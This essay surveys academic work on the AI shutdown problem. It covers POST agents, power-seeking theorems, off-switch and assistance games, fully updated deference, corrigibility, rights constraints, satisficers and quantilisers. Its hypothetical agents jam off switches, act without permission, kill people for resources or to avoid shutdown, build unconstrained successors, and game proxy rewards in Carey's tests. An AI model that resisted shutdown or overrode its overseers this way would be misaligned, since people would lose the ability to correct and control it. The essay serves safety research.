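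Thornley had made a broader complaint in a 2023 forum post called *there are no coherence theorems*. Writers on AI risk had long cited theorems as showing that any agent without a utility function is liable to choose a plan that is worse than another available plan, but according to Thornley, no theorem shows this. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem, for example, assumes that agents already meet its conditions and has nothing to do with exploitation. Money-pump arguments try to show that an agent can be exploited, but they need further premises, such as the one about ignoring the past, and a designer could build a machine that violates them.

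### An agent that is neutral about shutdown

Thornley proposes using incomplete preferences to build machines that let people switch them off. Suppose an agent with complete preferences is indifferent between being shut down early and being shut down late. If late shutdown becomes better by a single paperclip, the agent prefers it and may resist being shut down early. If late shutdown becomes slightly worse, the agent may try to get itself switched off early. Two theorems, one of them Thornley's, show that under mild conditions, including completeness, an agent will rarely be neutral about when people shut it down.

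Thornley proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories, or POST. A trajectory is roughly a possible life of the agent, ending in shutdown. A POST-agent has preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length, but none between trajectories of different lengths. Thornley defines preference by behaviour, so the agent always makes the same choice when it has a preference and chooses at random when it has none. A POST-agent that liked paperclips would always choose a two-day trajectory with 20 paperclips over a two-day trajectory with 19, but it would choose at random between a one-day trajectory with 10 and a two-day trajectory with a million.

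Together with some other conditions, POST implies what Thornley calls Neutrality+, which means that the agent maximises expected utility but ignores how likely each trajectory length is. In the table, the agent can work normally, with an even chance of running for one day or two, or use one paperclip's worth of wire to jam its off switch, which raises the chance of a second day to 99%.

| | Paperclips if it runs for one day | Paperclips if it runs for two days | Expected paperclips |
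|---|---|---|---|
| Work normally | 10 | 20 | 15 |
| Jam the switch | 9 | 19 | 18.9 |

An ordinary maximiser chooses by the last column, so it jams the switch. The POST-agent compares the two options at each length and finds that jamming loses a paperclip either way, so it works normally. Thornley compares the POST-agent to a person who is absolutely certain that they cannot affect their chance of dying at any moment.

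Ordinary training may not produce such an agent, because in the standard mathematical model of learning from rewards there is always a best policy that involves no randomness. Thornley's method gives the agent less reward for repeatedly choosing trajectories of the same length, and prevents it from observing or remembering the lengths it chose before, so it can do well only by choosing at random. He and his co-authors found that this worked in some simple agents. Nobody knows whether it would work in a highly capable one, but Thornley expects POST to be easier to instil than good values because it is simple and does not depend on complicated human preferences. He offers it as a third line of defence, in case an agent has bad goals and training has also failed to make it averse to resisting shutdown.

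A POST-agent must have no preference however good or bad one of the trajectories becomes. Thornley admits that his ice cream example differs in this respect, since someone who hates raisins would choose pistachio if the shop added raisins to the mint. But he sees no reason why gaps in preferences should have a maximum size.

A more serious limitation is that the agent keeps its goal. If jamming the switch didn't reduce the number of paperclips, the agent in the table would have no reason to avoid it. If killing people for their atoms yielded 12 paperclips in one day and 25 in two, it would kill them, since that is better at both lengths. A POST-agent that ranked trajectories by total welfare would likewise replace people with hedonium if it had time. POST helps only if people notice the danger and reach the switch first. Thornley's paper covers shutdown but not wider requirements, such as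 that the agent accept changes to its goals or ensure that any new agents it builds are also safe.

POST does not dispense with maximising either. Thornley notes that POST-agents have complete preferences once people deploy them, and Neutrality+ describes a maximiser that disregards one kind of probability. Still, if his method works, a capable agent could avoid both money pumps and the drive for self-preservation that the usual argument predicts.

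### From maximising to seizing power

Even an agent that maximises expected utility may not try to take resources from people. Tarsney asks what an observer could predict about a maximiser without knowing what it wants. He represents this ignorance by drawing the agent's utility function at random, in a way that favours no outcome over another, rules out no type of goal, and gives zero probability to an agent that values all outcomes equally. He defines an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes.

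Some of his results support the familiar worry. If one position lets an agent do everything it could do in another and more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the position extends the agent's abilities in every direction, as money or computing power might, the agent is almost certain to choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get there. Survival typically counts as power in this sense, because a surviving agent can choose to do nothing, which is a destroyed agent's only option, or it can do something else.

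Most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others, and in those cases the prediction can fail. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one outcome it chooses, leaving the other nine equally likely. In another, it can raise the chance of any one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine with about 8% each. The table shows the expected utility of each position for two kinds of agent.

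| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can favour one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0) | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An observer who does not know which kind of agent this is cannot predict which position it will choose. Tarsney generalises the example to prove that no ranking of all positions by power would reliably predict the choices of an agent with unknown goals. Prediction is easier when an agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Most maximisers would want such power, unless gaining it required very large sacrifices or they already expected to do very well without it. In a world of many competing powers, like the present one, the theory may predict rather little.

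Thorstad (2026) is more critical in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. He points out that he has plenty of uses for money but would not rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. A machine with several goals might likewise want power, but not at humanity's expense. The main formal argument he criticises is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues about agents that move between states and receive a reward in each. If the rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting goals are better served by keeping more options open as by keeping fewer. The model treats shutdown as a single state that the agent can never leave, so most of the shuffled goals are better served by avoiding it.

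Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent does harmless things such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. Since Dreamland contains more options than the rest of the model, the theorem implies that going there is the best choice under most goals. If so, designers can easily make dangerous agents harmless. But perhaps a clever agent would realise that counting one sheep is much like counting another. In that case the number of states is a poor guide to what the agent will choose, and the argument about shutdown fails too.

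Thorstad also questions how much we can learn about real agents by shuffling their goals. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. If the numbers were swapped, he would rob her. With more crimes on the list, most shuffles would make him a criminal, but this does not mean that he was lucky to turn out law-abiding, because the way people learn made some values much more likely than others. He thinks the same is true of an intelligent machine with even a moderately good capacity for moral learning.

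The two philosophers' conclusions are compatible, because they make different assumptions about what we know. Tarsney uses random goals to represent complete ignorance, and he says he has given no argument that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. Thorstad thinks that training gives us reason to expect some goals rather than others. Tarsney's model also leaves out agents that intrinsically dislike seeking power, and he suggests that, for an ignorant observer, such a dislike is no more likely than a liking for it. Thorstad would expect training to make the dislike more likely.

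Dreamland is a weaker objection to Tarsney's simplest results than to Turner's theorem. Tarsney's results apply only when one position includes everything that another offers, and an agent in Dreamland has given up the outside world. How reassuring Thorstad's reply is depends on how reliable training is. Tarsney remarks that even a 50% chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough to worry about.

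### Would a maximiser be overwhelmed?

In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that a strict maximiser could not cope with the real world. With about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, a game of chess has around 4 × 10⁸⁸ possible sequences, more than there are particles in the universe. Outside chess, the possibilities have no limit. A machine trying to remove every obstacle to making paperclips would have to consider termites, sunspots, nesting birds and every human being, then all the ways of dealing with each, then how those measures might interfere with each other.

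Heylighen believes that living things avoid this explosion because evolution has given them many separate values that direct their attention to what is relevant. He argues that language models absorb similar values from human writing, which is why one asked to design a paperclip factory would never propose using human flesh. He thinks a machine pursuing only one goal would lack this guidance and so would be astronomically unlikely to gain the power to exterminate humanity.

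The arithmetic is right, but it rules out only an agent that examines every possibility. Chess programs have a single goal, and they beat the best human players without examining anything close to 10⁸⁸ sequences. They concentrate on moves that seem likely to help them win, whether or not those moves reflect any human value. A paperclip maximiser could likewise concentrate on promising plans, and would need to remove only the obstacles worth removing. Heylighen accepts that more computing power greatly improves performance at chess, coding and theorem proving, but he regards these as unusually well-structured problems.

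Language models also handle an enormous range of possibilities without listing them. Heylighen calculates that a 500-word answer using a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms, yet a model writes a good one by looking only at the next few likely steps. Tarsney describes agents built on such models that turn a user's objective into a plan, carry it out and adjust it as results come in. Heylighen would say they manage this because they have absorbed human values. But an agent can know which plans people find workable without sharing people's aims, and a paperclip maximiser could use that knowledge to narrow its search.

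Heylighen's doubts fit open-ended research better. He cites early results by Kirgis and colleagues (2026) suggesting that AI agents still do significantly worse than humans on open-ended research questions, even with plenty of computing power. Such systems are far from the perfect optimisers in the theorems about proxies. However, a machine would only need better plans than the people trying to stop it to be dangerous.

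## Can the goal give weight to what other people want?

Even if capable agents turn out to be maximisers, their designers may have some choice about what they maximise. The paperclip maximiser and the maximising altruist both carry out their plans whether or not anyone else agrees. Designers could try to change this by writing other people's wishes into the goal. An agent might maximise human preferences while remaining unsure what they are, care only about staying open to correction, or respect other people's rights whatever its other goals are.

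### Learning what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and his colleagues model a person and a machine as players in an assistance game. Both try to satisfy the person's preferences, but only the person knows what these are. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists the principles behind the design. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible, it is uncertain at first what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behaviour. If the machine served many people, its goal would resemble preference utilitarianism and raise the same problem of how to count sadists' preferences, so the basic model has just one person.

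In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask whether such a machine would let its owner switch it off. The machine moves first and has three options. It can act at once, disabling its off switch if necessary. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0 to the owner. Or it can announce its plan and wait for the owner to allow the action or press the switch.

Suppose the machine assigns a probability of 0.6 to an action being worth +10 to the owner and 0.4 to it being worth −20, and that the owner knows which value is correct.

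| Machine's choice | If the action is worth +10 (0.6) | If it is worth −20 (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Waiting is best because the owner will allow the action only if it is good. A paperclip maximiser would make fewer paperclips if someone switched it off, but switching off this machine doesn't set back its goal, because the owner would do so only to stop an action that the machine would avoid if it had more information.

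Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the owner always allows good actions and stops bad ones, waiting is never worse than the other options. Waiting is strictly better whenever the machine gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. The result depends on the owner's decision carrying information about the action's value. Random lightning strikes that switched the machine off would carry no such information, so the machine would gain nothing by staying exposed to them.

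The incentive to ask first can be very small. Neth (2025) works through Russell's example of Rob, an AI assistant that might book Alice an expensive hotel, in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*. If the booking's value to Alice is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, booking without asking is worth 10 on average and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking without asking is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5. The model leaves out the time Alice spends answering. If it subtracted even one unit for that time, Rob would book the room without asking in the second case.

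### When the machine trusts itself more

People also make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool with no one else in the car, and say it would be irresponsible for the car to show the child a big red off switch. The car is fairly sure what it should do, and the toddler is a poor judge of whether the car is doing it.

Adults can be in the toddler's position too. Suppose the machine thinks an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −5 with probability 0.1, and that its owner gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. Acting at once is worth 9 − 0.5 = 8.5. If the machine waits, there is an 81% chance that the action is good and the owner allows it, which adds 8.1, and a 1% chance that it is bad and the owner allows it by mistake, which subtracts 0.05. Waiting is therefore worth 8.05, so the machine acts without permission. With these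 odds, it would defer only to an owner who was wrong less than about 5% of the time. In the example with +10 and −20, it would still defer to an owner who was wrong 40% of the time, because it has much more to learn from the owner's answer.

For a machine whose estimates follow a bell curve, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a formula for the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options:

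advantage of waiting = σ² × r − |μ| × P(C)

Here μ is the machine's average estimate of the action's value, and σ² is the variance of that estimate, a measure of its uncertainty. The term r is how sharply the owner's probability of allowing an action rises with its value, and P(C) is the probability that the owner overrules the machine's best guess. The machine has more reason to wait when the owner is more perceptive and its own estimate is more uncertain. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) similarly describes the agent as deciding whether to trust its own belief or the human.

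Overconfidence makes a machine hard to correct, but designers can't solve the problem by making it as uncertain as possible. A machine that is too uncertain can't tell which of its many possible actions is worth proposing, so it does less good. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, calls such lost performance a safety tax and argues that technical solutions to the shutdown problem impose a high one. Strict obedience also has a drawback. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes an earlier result that a machine acting on a fallible person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows instructions literally. Acting on those preferences is welcome in the toddler's car, but less so when the machine has misjudged the situation, because it relies on its own estimates of how good its plan is and how reliable its owner is.

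Deference can fail even if the owner never makes a mistake. Neth points out that Rob might mishear Alice's "no" as "yes", which has much the same effect as Alice giving the wrong answer. Rob might also not want to learn. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case, as many people do, sometimes prefers to avoid evidence because it could be misleading. An agent that isn't certain it will update its beliefs correctly can also have reason to refuse free information, and no realistic machine can rely on updating perfectly because the computation is too hard. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a human and a machine who each know things the other does not. Although both are rational and want the same outcome, the machine may avoid shutdown because the human would decide without knowing what the machine knows. Giving either of them more information can make the machine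 less willing to defer.

A deeper objection is that there may be no human utility function to learn. *The Specification Trap* (2025) draws on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that some values have no common measure, and distinguishes uncertainty about which utility function a person has from uncertainty about whether they have one. An assistance-game machine represents only the first kind, so if a person's preferences had gaps, it would keep trying to estimate utilities that don't exist.

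### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the machine can learn what its owner wants only from the owner's decision about the switch. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a machine with other sources of information might disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide. *Problem of fully updated deference*, a wiki article, turns this into a general objection. The machine has a reason to defer only while people know something about its goal that it doesn't. It could do better by extracting that knowledge and then acting alone. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

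In *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagines a machine with three theories about what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and a programmer screams and lunges for the off switch. The machine infers that blue paperclips were wrong and considers the other two theories equally likely. The scores in the table are illustrative. They assume that people would pursue what they really want after a shutdown, and that the result would score 60 out of 100 under the correct theory.

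| Machine's choice | If red paperclips are right | If yellow staples are right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make red paperclips | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Make half of each | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Allow the shutdown | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Resist, find out, then make the right one | 99 | 99 | 99 |

Without the last row, the machine would allow the shutdown. If it had a thousand theories instead of two, a guess would be worth only 0.1 on average, so it would defer even if people's own efforts scored 1. But the last row scores highest, so the machine asks people which colour they like, they say red, and it kills them all and fills the universe with red paperclips.

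Designers could try to make the machine believe that it has nothing more to learn by observation, but the wiki article argues that this removes its reason to defer to people. If human behaviour is unrelated to the correct theory, the machine has no reason to prefer people's choices to its own. If people can do something fairly good according to every remaining theory, a more capable machine can probably do something better according to all of them.

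Russell replied to Alexander that the machine in the example would have to start out certain that people want a universe filled with office supplies, and that a sensible designer would start it with a much wider range of theories. He added that the machine's final theory could be slightly wrong and still give people 99.9% of what they could have had, far more than they would manage alone. He also noted that "keep observing" is itself an action. It might use scarce resources or block a railway line, so unless it is guaranteed to be harmless, the machine should propose it and wait for an answer.

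Yudkowsky answered that the machine stops learning when it expects no more useful evidence, even if it is still uncertain, and then maximises the average of its remaining theories. He believes any learning rule people now know how to write would leave this average far from human values. Nobody would need to switch off a machine with a perfect rule, but if the rule were faulty, the machine would not let anyone correct it.

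Alexander thinks the disagreement comes down to whether the machine could end up with a mistaken view of what people want that nobody can correct. If one of the machine's theories is true and it learns well, its eventual refusal to defer does little harm, because it knows what people want. If none of its theories is true, people need the off switch, but the machine's uncertainty no longer protects the switch. The agent at the railway junction agreed with people about three states out of four and still crashed the trains, so Russell's 99.9% is reassuring only if designers can tell that the remaining error is harmless.

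An assistance-game machine with a wide range of theories about what people want would do well in the ordinary paperclip case, since it would learn from people's horror at its first few factories that they had not meant this. Hedonium is a harder test because some evidence suggests that people do want it. Alexander observes that heroin, or an electric current, would probably increase the signs of reward in his brain the most. A machine that judged his wishes by those signs would try to put him in something like Nozick's experience machine, and might dismiss his protests as mistakes. Neth also mentions the worry that a machine could change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, which an off switch would not prevent.

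*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives efficient methods for a person and an assistant to learn nearly optimal behaviour through repeated interaction. These methods help with learning within the game, but the designers still have to specify how human behaviour relates to human wishes.

### Openness to correction as the only goal

In an assistance game, the machine defers to people as a means of serving them well, so it stops deferring when it finds a better way to serve them. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes making deference the goal itself. *Corrigibility as a Singular Target* (Potham and Harms, 2025) describes an AI whose overriding goal is to empower certain people, its principals, to guide, correct and control it.

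Researchers call an agent of this kind corrigible. Under a 2015 definition that Thorstad quotes, a corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves their ability to correct it as it changes. This is a much stronger requirement than POST-agency, which only stops an agent from giving up something it values to influence when it shuts down. Thorstad's dog is a modest example of this attitude. On a walk, the dog picks up something he would prefer to eat, but he drops it when Thorstad asks.

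If you asked Harms's agent for coffee, it would check that you wanted the coffee hot and black and that the cup wouldn't burn you, then fetch it. It would choose plans that people can understand and reverse. It wouldn't need a detailed theory of human values, because it would leave moral judgements to its principals.

Harms wants corrigibility to be the only goal because any other goal gives the agent something to protect. If designers train an agent to be both corrigible and ethical, and its ethics come out slightly wrong, it may resist correction because it believes the correction is unethical. A purely corrigible agent has no such reason to resist, and even a mostly corrigible one might help its principals find and fix its remaining defects.

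The main doubt about this argument is that an agent learns to protect itself from interference as training makes it more competent, and it may come to resist interference by its principals too. Harms accepts that nobody knows which tendency would be stronger. When he discussed the proposal in an interview recorded in October 2025, essentially no one had tested it, and he was looking for collaborators.

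Even if the training worked perfectly, the agent would offer no protection from a bad operator. If its principals told it to build a biological weapon, it would make sure they understood the consequences and then build it. Harms thinks misuse is probably the plan's greatest flaw. He suggests that the principals might be a group of about five people, chosen by various governments for their wisdom and able to give orders only by consensus. This would make misuse less likely, but everyone else would still have to trust the group.

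A corrigible agent turning a city into paperclips would stop as soon as its principals told it to. But if its principals were committed total utilitarians who ordered it to turn the Earth into hedonium, it would ask them to confirm the order and then carry it out. People who objected would have no say, because the agent's goal refers only to its principals. And if designers turned the principals' power over the agent into a score to be maximised, the score would omit everybody else's freedom, among other goods.

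### Niceness and boundaries

Carlsmith suggests that Clippy and the total utilitarian both lack niceness, by which he means giving some weight to other agents' preferences for their own sake. If you woke up in an alien civilisation, the aliens' wish not to die would be a reason not to kill them, even if you disliked how they lived and were strong enough to get away with it. A nice agent helps the aliens when doing so requires little sacrifice, and it doesn't enslave or oppress them. It doesn't have to adopt their goals as its own or help with evil ones.

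A large part of being nice is respecting other people's boundaries. *the technology of liberalism* contrasts a utilitarianism that maximises welfare by whatever means necessary with a liberalism that gives each person a sphere others can't violate. Carlsmith imagines a sect of kind, scrupulously law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on paperclips and keep stacks of them in their back yards. A total utilitarian has to regret this, since a yard full of hedonium would be better, while a liberal thinks that what people do in their own yards is their business.

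Carlsmith then supposes that the sect grows rich by honest work until it controls most of the resources of the future. Nobody dies, and everyone else keeps a domain that is enormous by today's standards, but most of the reachable galaxies become paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but that it differs from killing people and taking their property and would do much less to justify using force against the sect.

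A machine that respected boundaries might produce a similar future. If its goal were to make paperclips, it would leave people their lives and their planet and use the empty galaxies. If its goal were to make hedonium, the result would be roughly Bostrom's compromise, which sets aside a preserve for people.

Someone has to decide where the boundaries are. Carlsmith asks whether wild animals have a right to their territory, and whether a government may tax rich paperclippers to help poor staple-makers. He doesn't claim that human ethics has settled such questions. A machine would raise new ones. For example, it could leave every person and house untouched but build something in space that blocked the sunlight, so the list of what belongs to people would need to include sunlight. Most people also think that some boundaries should sometimes be overridden, such as when a parent is abusing a child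 at home.

### Respecting a right or minimising violations

Designers who had settled on a list of rights would still need to decide how the agent should treat them. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick describes two options. The agent could aim to minimise the total number of rights violations, which he calls a "utilitarianism of rights". Or it could treat rights as side constraints, which limit what the agent itself may do in pursuit of any goal. In his example, a mob is about to kill and burn its way through part of a town, and punishing a man known to be innocent would calm it. An official who wants to minimise violations has a reason to punish him, but a side constraint would forbid it.

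Suppose a maximiser can prevent five murders only by committing one. If its score is minus the number of murders, killing gets −1 and refusing gets −5, so it kills. A side constraint against killing removes that option regardless of its score, and the agent chooses the best of those that remain.

A more careful score might count only the murders that the agent itself commits. The agent would then refuse to kill one person to stop somebody else from killing five. But suppose it has set a device running that will kill five people tomorrow, and it can stop the device only by killing someone today. It would kill that person, because one murder of its own scores better than five. To rule this out, the score could count only what the agent does now. But then an agent that also wants paperclips can see that its scruples will leave it with fewer paperclips tomorrow, and today's score doesn't discourage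 it from deleting those scruples.

### The price of a violation

The designers might instead subtract a penalty for each violation. Take the machine that can produce 49,510 units of welfare if it leaves people 1% of its resources, or 50,000 if it kills them. With a penalty of 10,000 for killing everyone, killing is worth only 40,000, so it lets them live. Now suppose there is a probability q that the survivors will switch it off and take back the resources, from which they would get 1,000 units. Sparing them then has an expected value of

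49,510 − 48,510q

which is less than 40,000 once q is above about 0.2. At that point, the machine pays the penalty and kills them. A penalty of 60,000 would prevent this, but only until the machine found a larger prize. Any finite penalty can be outweighed, and this machine hopes to fill galaxies.

An infinite penalty can't be outweighed, but it leaves the agent unable to choose. Driving a patient to hospital carries some risk of killing a pedestrian, and leaving the patient at home is risky too. Any probability above zero, multiplied by an infinite penalty, gives an infinite expected loss, so both options score minus infinity, and so does deliberate murder. Nozick raised this problem for theories of rights when he asked how small a probability of harm would still violate someone's rights.

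One way to avoid arithmetic with infinities is to rank goals in strict order, so that no amount of a lower goal makes up for any loss of a higher one. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) uses a small set of goals to guarantee corrigibility in a version of the off-switch game. *The Oversight Game* (2025) notes that these goals are in strict order and that the guarantee doesn't require the agent to be unsure what people want. The earlier problem with risk comes back if the highest goal is to minimise the probability of killing anyone. Lower goals would then matter only when two options carried exactly the same risk, so the agent would devote everything it had to reducing a risk of one in a trillion, much as Bostrom's agent never finishes checking its 32 paperclips.

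A rule could allow small risks, for instance by forbidding only acts with more than a one in a million chance of killing someone. The agent could then drive to the hospital. It could also perform a million acts that each carried half the permitted risk, which together would have about a 39% chance of killing at least one person. Applying the limit to the combined risk of everything the agent ever does would prevent this, but would also forbid a long career of ordinary, useful driving.

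People can live with rough rules like this because they seldom exploit them as far as they can, but a maximiser would. If the rule forbade it to kill, it could buy up all the farmland, persuade people not to have children, or build a second machine that wasn't bound by the rule.

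## Does it help to limit how hard the agent optimises?

All these goals become dangerous when an agent pursues them as far as it can. Designers might therefore accept an imperfect goal and limit how hard the agent pursues it. The theorems about proxies give some support for this, since most of them predict harm only under very strong optimisation. Restraint is a bigger sacrifice when the goal is welfare than when it is paperclips. Nobody minds if a machine stops at a million paperclips, but one that stops improving welfare early leaves people worse off than it could have made them.

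### A target of one million paperclips

The simplest way to restrain an agent is to give it a fixed target, such as exactly one million paperclips, so that it gains nothing by making more. But in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom points out that the agent could never be certain it had made them, because its memories might be false, so it would keep checking for ever.

The agent keeps recounting because it is still a maximiser. Its utility is 1 if there are exactly a million paperclips and 0 otherwise, so its expected utility is the probability that it has succeeded. If one count leaves it 99.9% sure of success and a second would leave it 99.9999% sure, the second count adds about 0.001 to its expected utility, while stopping adds nothing. A wider target, such as anything from 900,000 to 1.1 million paperclips, has the same flaw because the probability of success still never reaches 1.

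Designers could penalise the agent for the resources it uses, so that it stopped once the penalty for another count outweighed the gain. But the penalty would have to cover everything of value that the agent might use up, because the agent could use anything left out without being penalised.

A deadline is more promising. If the agent must make a million paperclips by midnight, nothing it does after midnight can affect whether it succeeded, so it has no reason to keep counting. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, also points out that short time horizons make long-term investments in infrastructure less attractive than direct work. But the wording matters, because an agent told to fetch milk "as soon as possible" could deliver the milk and then spend for ever confirming that it had. A deadline also doesn't limit what the agent does beforehand, which could be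 a lot if the agent is fast enough.

Deadlines and fixed targets work badly when the goal is welfare. An agent told to produce ten billion happy people can't observe happiness directly, so it would have even more to check than an agent counting paperclips. Much of the good a powerful agent could do, such as curing diseases, would also take longer than a safe deadline would allow.

### Settling for good enough

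A satisficer accepts any option that is good enough. The economist Herbert Simon used the idea to describe how people make decisions when finding the best option would take too much effort. A satisficing agent might accept any plan with at least a 95% chance of producing a million paperclips. Once it was 99.9% sure of success, it would have no reason to recount the paperclips.

However, the satisficer would also have no reason to avoid counting again. Its threshold only separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, and the acceptable ones include turning the Earth into counting machines and building a maximiser to do the job. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), points out that maximising can be an extremely effective way to satisfice. A satisficer that looked for the easiest acceptable plan might even prefer to build a maximiser, if writing one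 took less work than running a paperclip factory.

The utilitarian machine shows the same weakness. Suppose again that it has 1,000 units of resources, each of which yields 1 unit of welfare if used to support people and 50 if turned into hedonium. With a threshold of 40,000 units of welfare, the machine could leave people about a fifth of the resources. It could also kill everyone and turn all the resources into hedonium, since the resulting 50,000 units of welfare would meet the threshold too. If the threshold were 49,600, the machine could not leave people even 1% of the resources. A low threshold therefore lets the machine spare people but doesn't require it to. A total utilitarian would object to the low threshold anyway, because the 10,000 units of welfare given up are ten times what people could produce with all the resources.

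### Choosing at random from the better actions

Jessica Taylor, then a research fellow at MIRI, proposed a more precise restraint in 2015. Her quantiliser works in four steps:

1. It starts with a base distribution, which gives each action a probability. This might be how likely a person would be to take that action.
2. It ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best-ranked actions whose base probabilities add up to a chosen fraction, q, and counts only part of the last action if necessary.
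4. It picks one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities.

MIRI gives the example of a system that must make money on the stock market and doesn't care whether it causes a crash. The table uses invented figures for such a system.

| Action | Expected profit | Ordinary person | Quantiliser, q = 10% | Quantiliser, q = 1% | Maximiser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cause a crash and buy cheaply | 100 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 100% |
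| Research companies carefully | 8 | 19.9% | 99% | 90% | 0% |
| Buy a bit of everything | 5 | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Guess | 2 | 30% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When q is 10%, causing the crash makes up 0.1 of the 10 percentage points that the quantiliser chooses from, and careful research makes up the rest. The quantiliser invests far better than an ordinary person and usually doesn't cause a crash.

Since the agent discards all but a fraction q of the base distribution and scales up what remains, no action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was. This gives Taylor's guarantee:

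expected cost of the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base distribution

Provided that the harm left out of the utility function is never negative, a quantiliser with q at 10% has at most ten times the expected harm of ordinary behaviour, and one with q at 1% has at most a hundred times. The designers only need to know that ordinary behaviour seldom does much harm, not which actions are harmful or why. According to MIRI, quantilising is also the best strategy among those that limit harm in this way.

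The table shows the highest risk that the guarantee allows if one ordinary action in a million is catastrophic. The last column assumes 1,000 independent decisions, each with the risk in the middle column.

| q | Risk per decision | Risk over 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (imitates people) | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1% |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 63% |

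The true risk may be much lower, because the upper limit assumes that every catastrophic action is among those the agent ranks highest. But an agent that made 1,000 decisions a day could quickly use up this margin of safety.

Taylor's design also partly answers the objection that a satisficer might build a maximiser. If people very rarely hand their decisions to a maximiser, a quantiliser will rarely do so either. *Embedded Agency* (2019) raises the related worry that a quantiliser has no special reason to keep quantilising when it improves itself or builds new agents. The base distribution protects against this only if it makes such steps rare, but programmers routinely write software that maximises something.

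### Which actions count as ordinary

A quantiliser's safety comes entirely from its base distribution. Cross and colleagues put an agent in charge of two railway switches, and it wrongly values a crash above the other three possible states. With those values, if the base distribution treats all four states as equally likely, a quantiliser with q at 50% crashes the trains half the time, and one with q at 25% always crashes them. If the base distribution comes from human signallers who cause a crash one time in a million, a quantiliser with q at 1% causes one at most one time in 10,000.

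*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) analyses quantilisers, among other decision rules, using a base distribution that treats all outcomes as equally likely. Its argument that such decision-makers tend to seek power is a good reason not to build that kind of quantiliser. The argument is weaker against a quantiliser whose base distribution comes from human behaviour, because humans rarely try to take over the world.

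Human behaviour is hard to turn into a base distribution, however. An accurate model of one person might predict that person's next action with near certainty. The quantiliser would then have almost nothing to choose from, and the small probabilities given to other actions might reflect the model's errors more than anything the person would do. A language model trained to imitate many people's writing offers more variety. If designers drew 100 plans from it and kept the one with the highest score, no plan would be more than 100 times as likely as before, which is the same limit as with q at 1%. The designers would still have to trust that the model seldom produces a catastrophic plan.

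### Catastrophes that take several steps

Repeated decisions can be far more dangerous than the table suggests if they build on each other. Suppose a catastrophe requires ten moves in a row, and a person would make the required move one time in ten at each point. They would then make all ten about once in 10 billion attempts. Suppose also that each required move has the highest score available at that point. A quantiliser with q at 10% that chooses one move at a time will make every one of them. Each move is only ten times as likely as it would be for a person, which is within the guarantee, but the catastrophe is now certain.

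The agent could instead choose a complete plan at the start, so that the factor of ten applied once to the whole sequence. Comparing every possible plan quickly becomes impractical, but *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilisation to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, which shows that quantilisation need not be fundamentally harder than ordinary optimisation. The agent gains less by picking from the best tenth of complete plans than by choosing afresh at every step, which would let it do much better than people each time.

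### Tests on three simulated tasks

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compared quantilisers with maximisers and with agents that only imitated people, using tasks that each had a proxy a maximiser could exploit.

In the first task, a car had to get out of a valley and reach a finish line as quickly as possible, but the proxy rewarded it for being further to the right. The maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish. In the next task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forwards, but the proxy measured how far it leaned, so the maximiser leaned forwards and fell over. In the last, a pinball game, the maximiser trapped the ball between two bumpers to score points indefinitely. Carey treated this trick as unwanted and subtracted a penalty for it from the true score.

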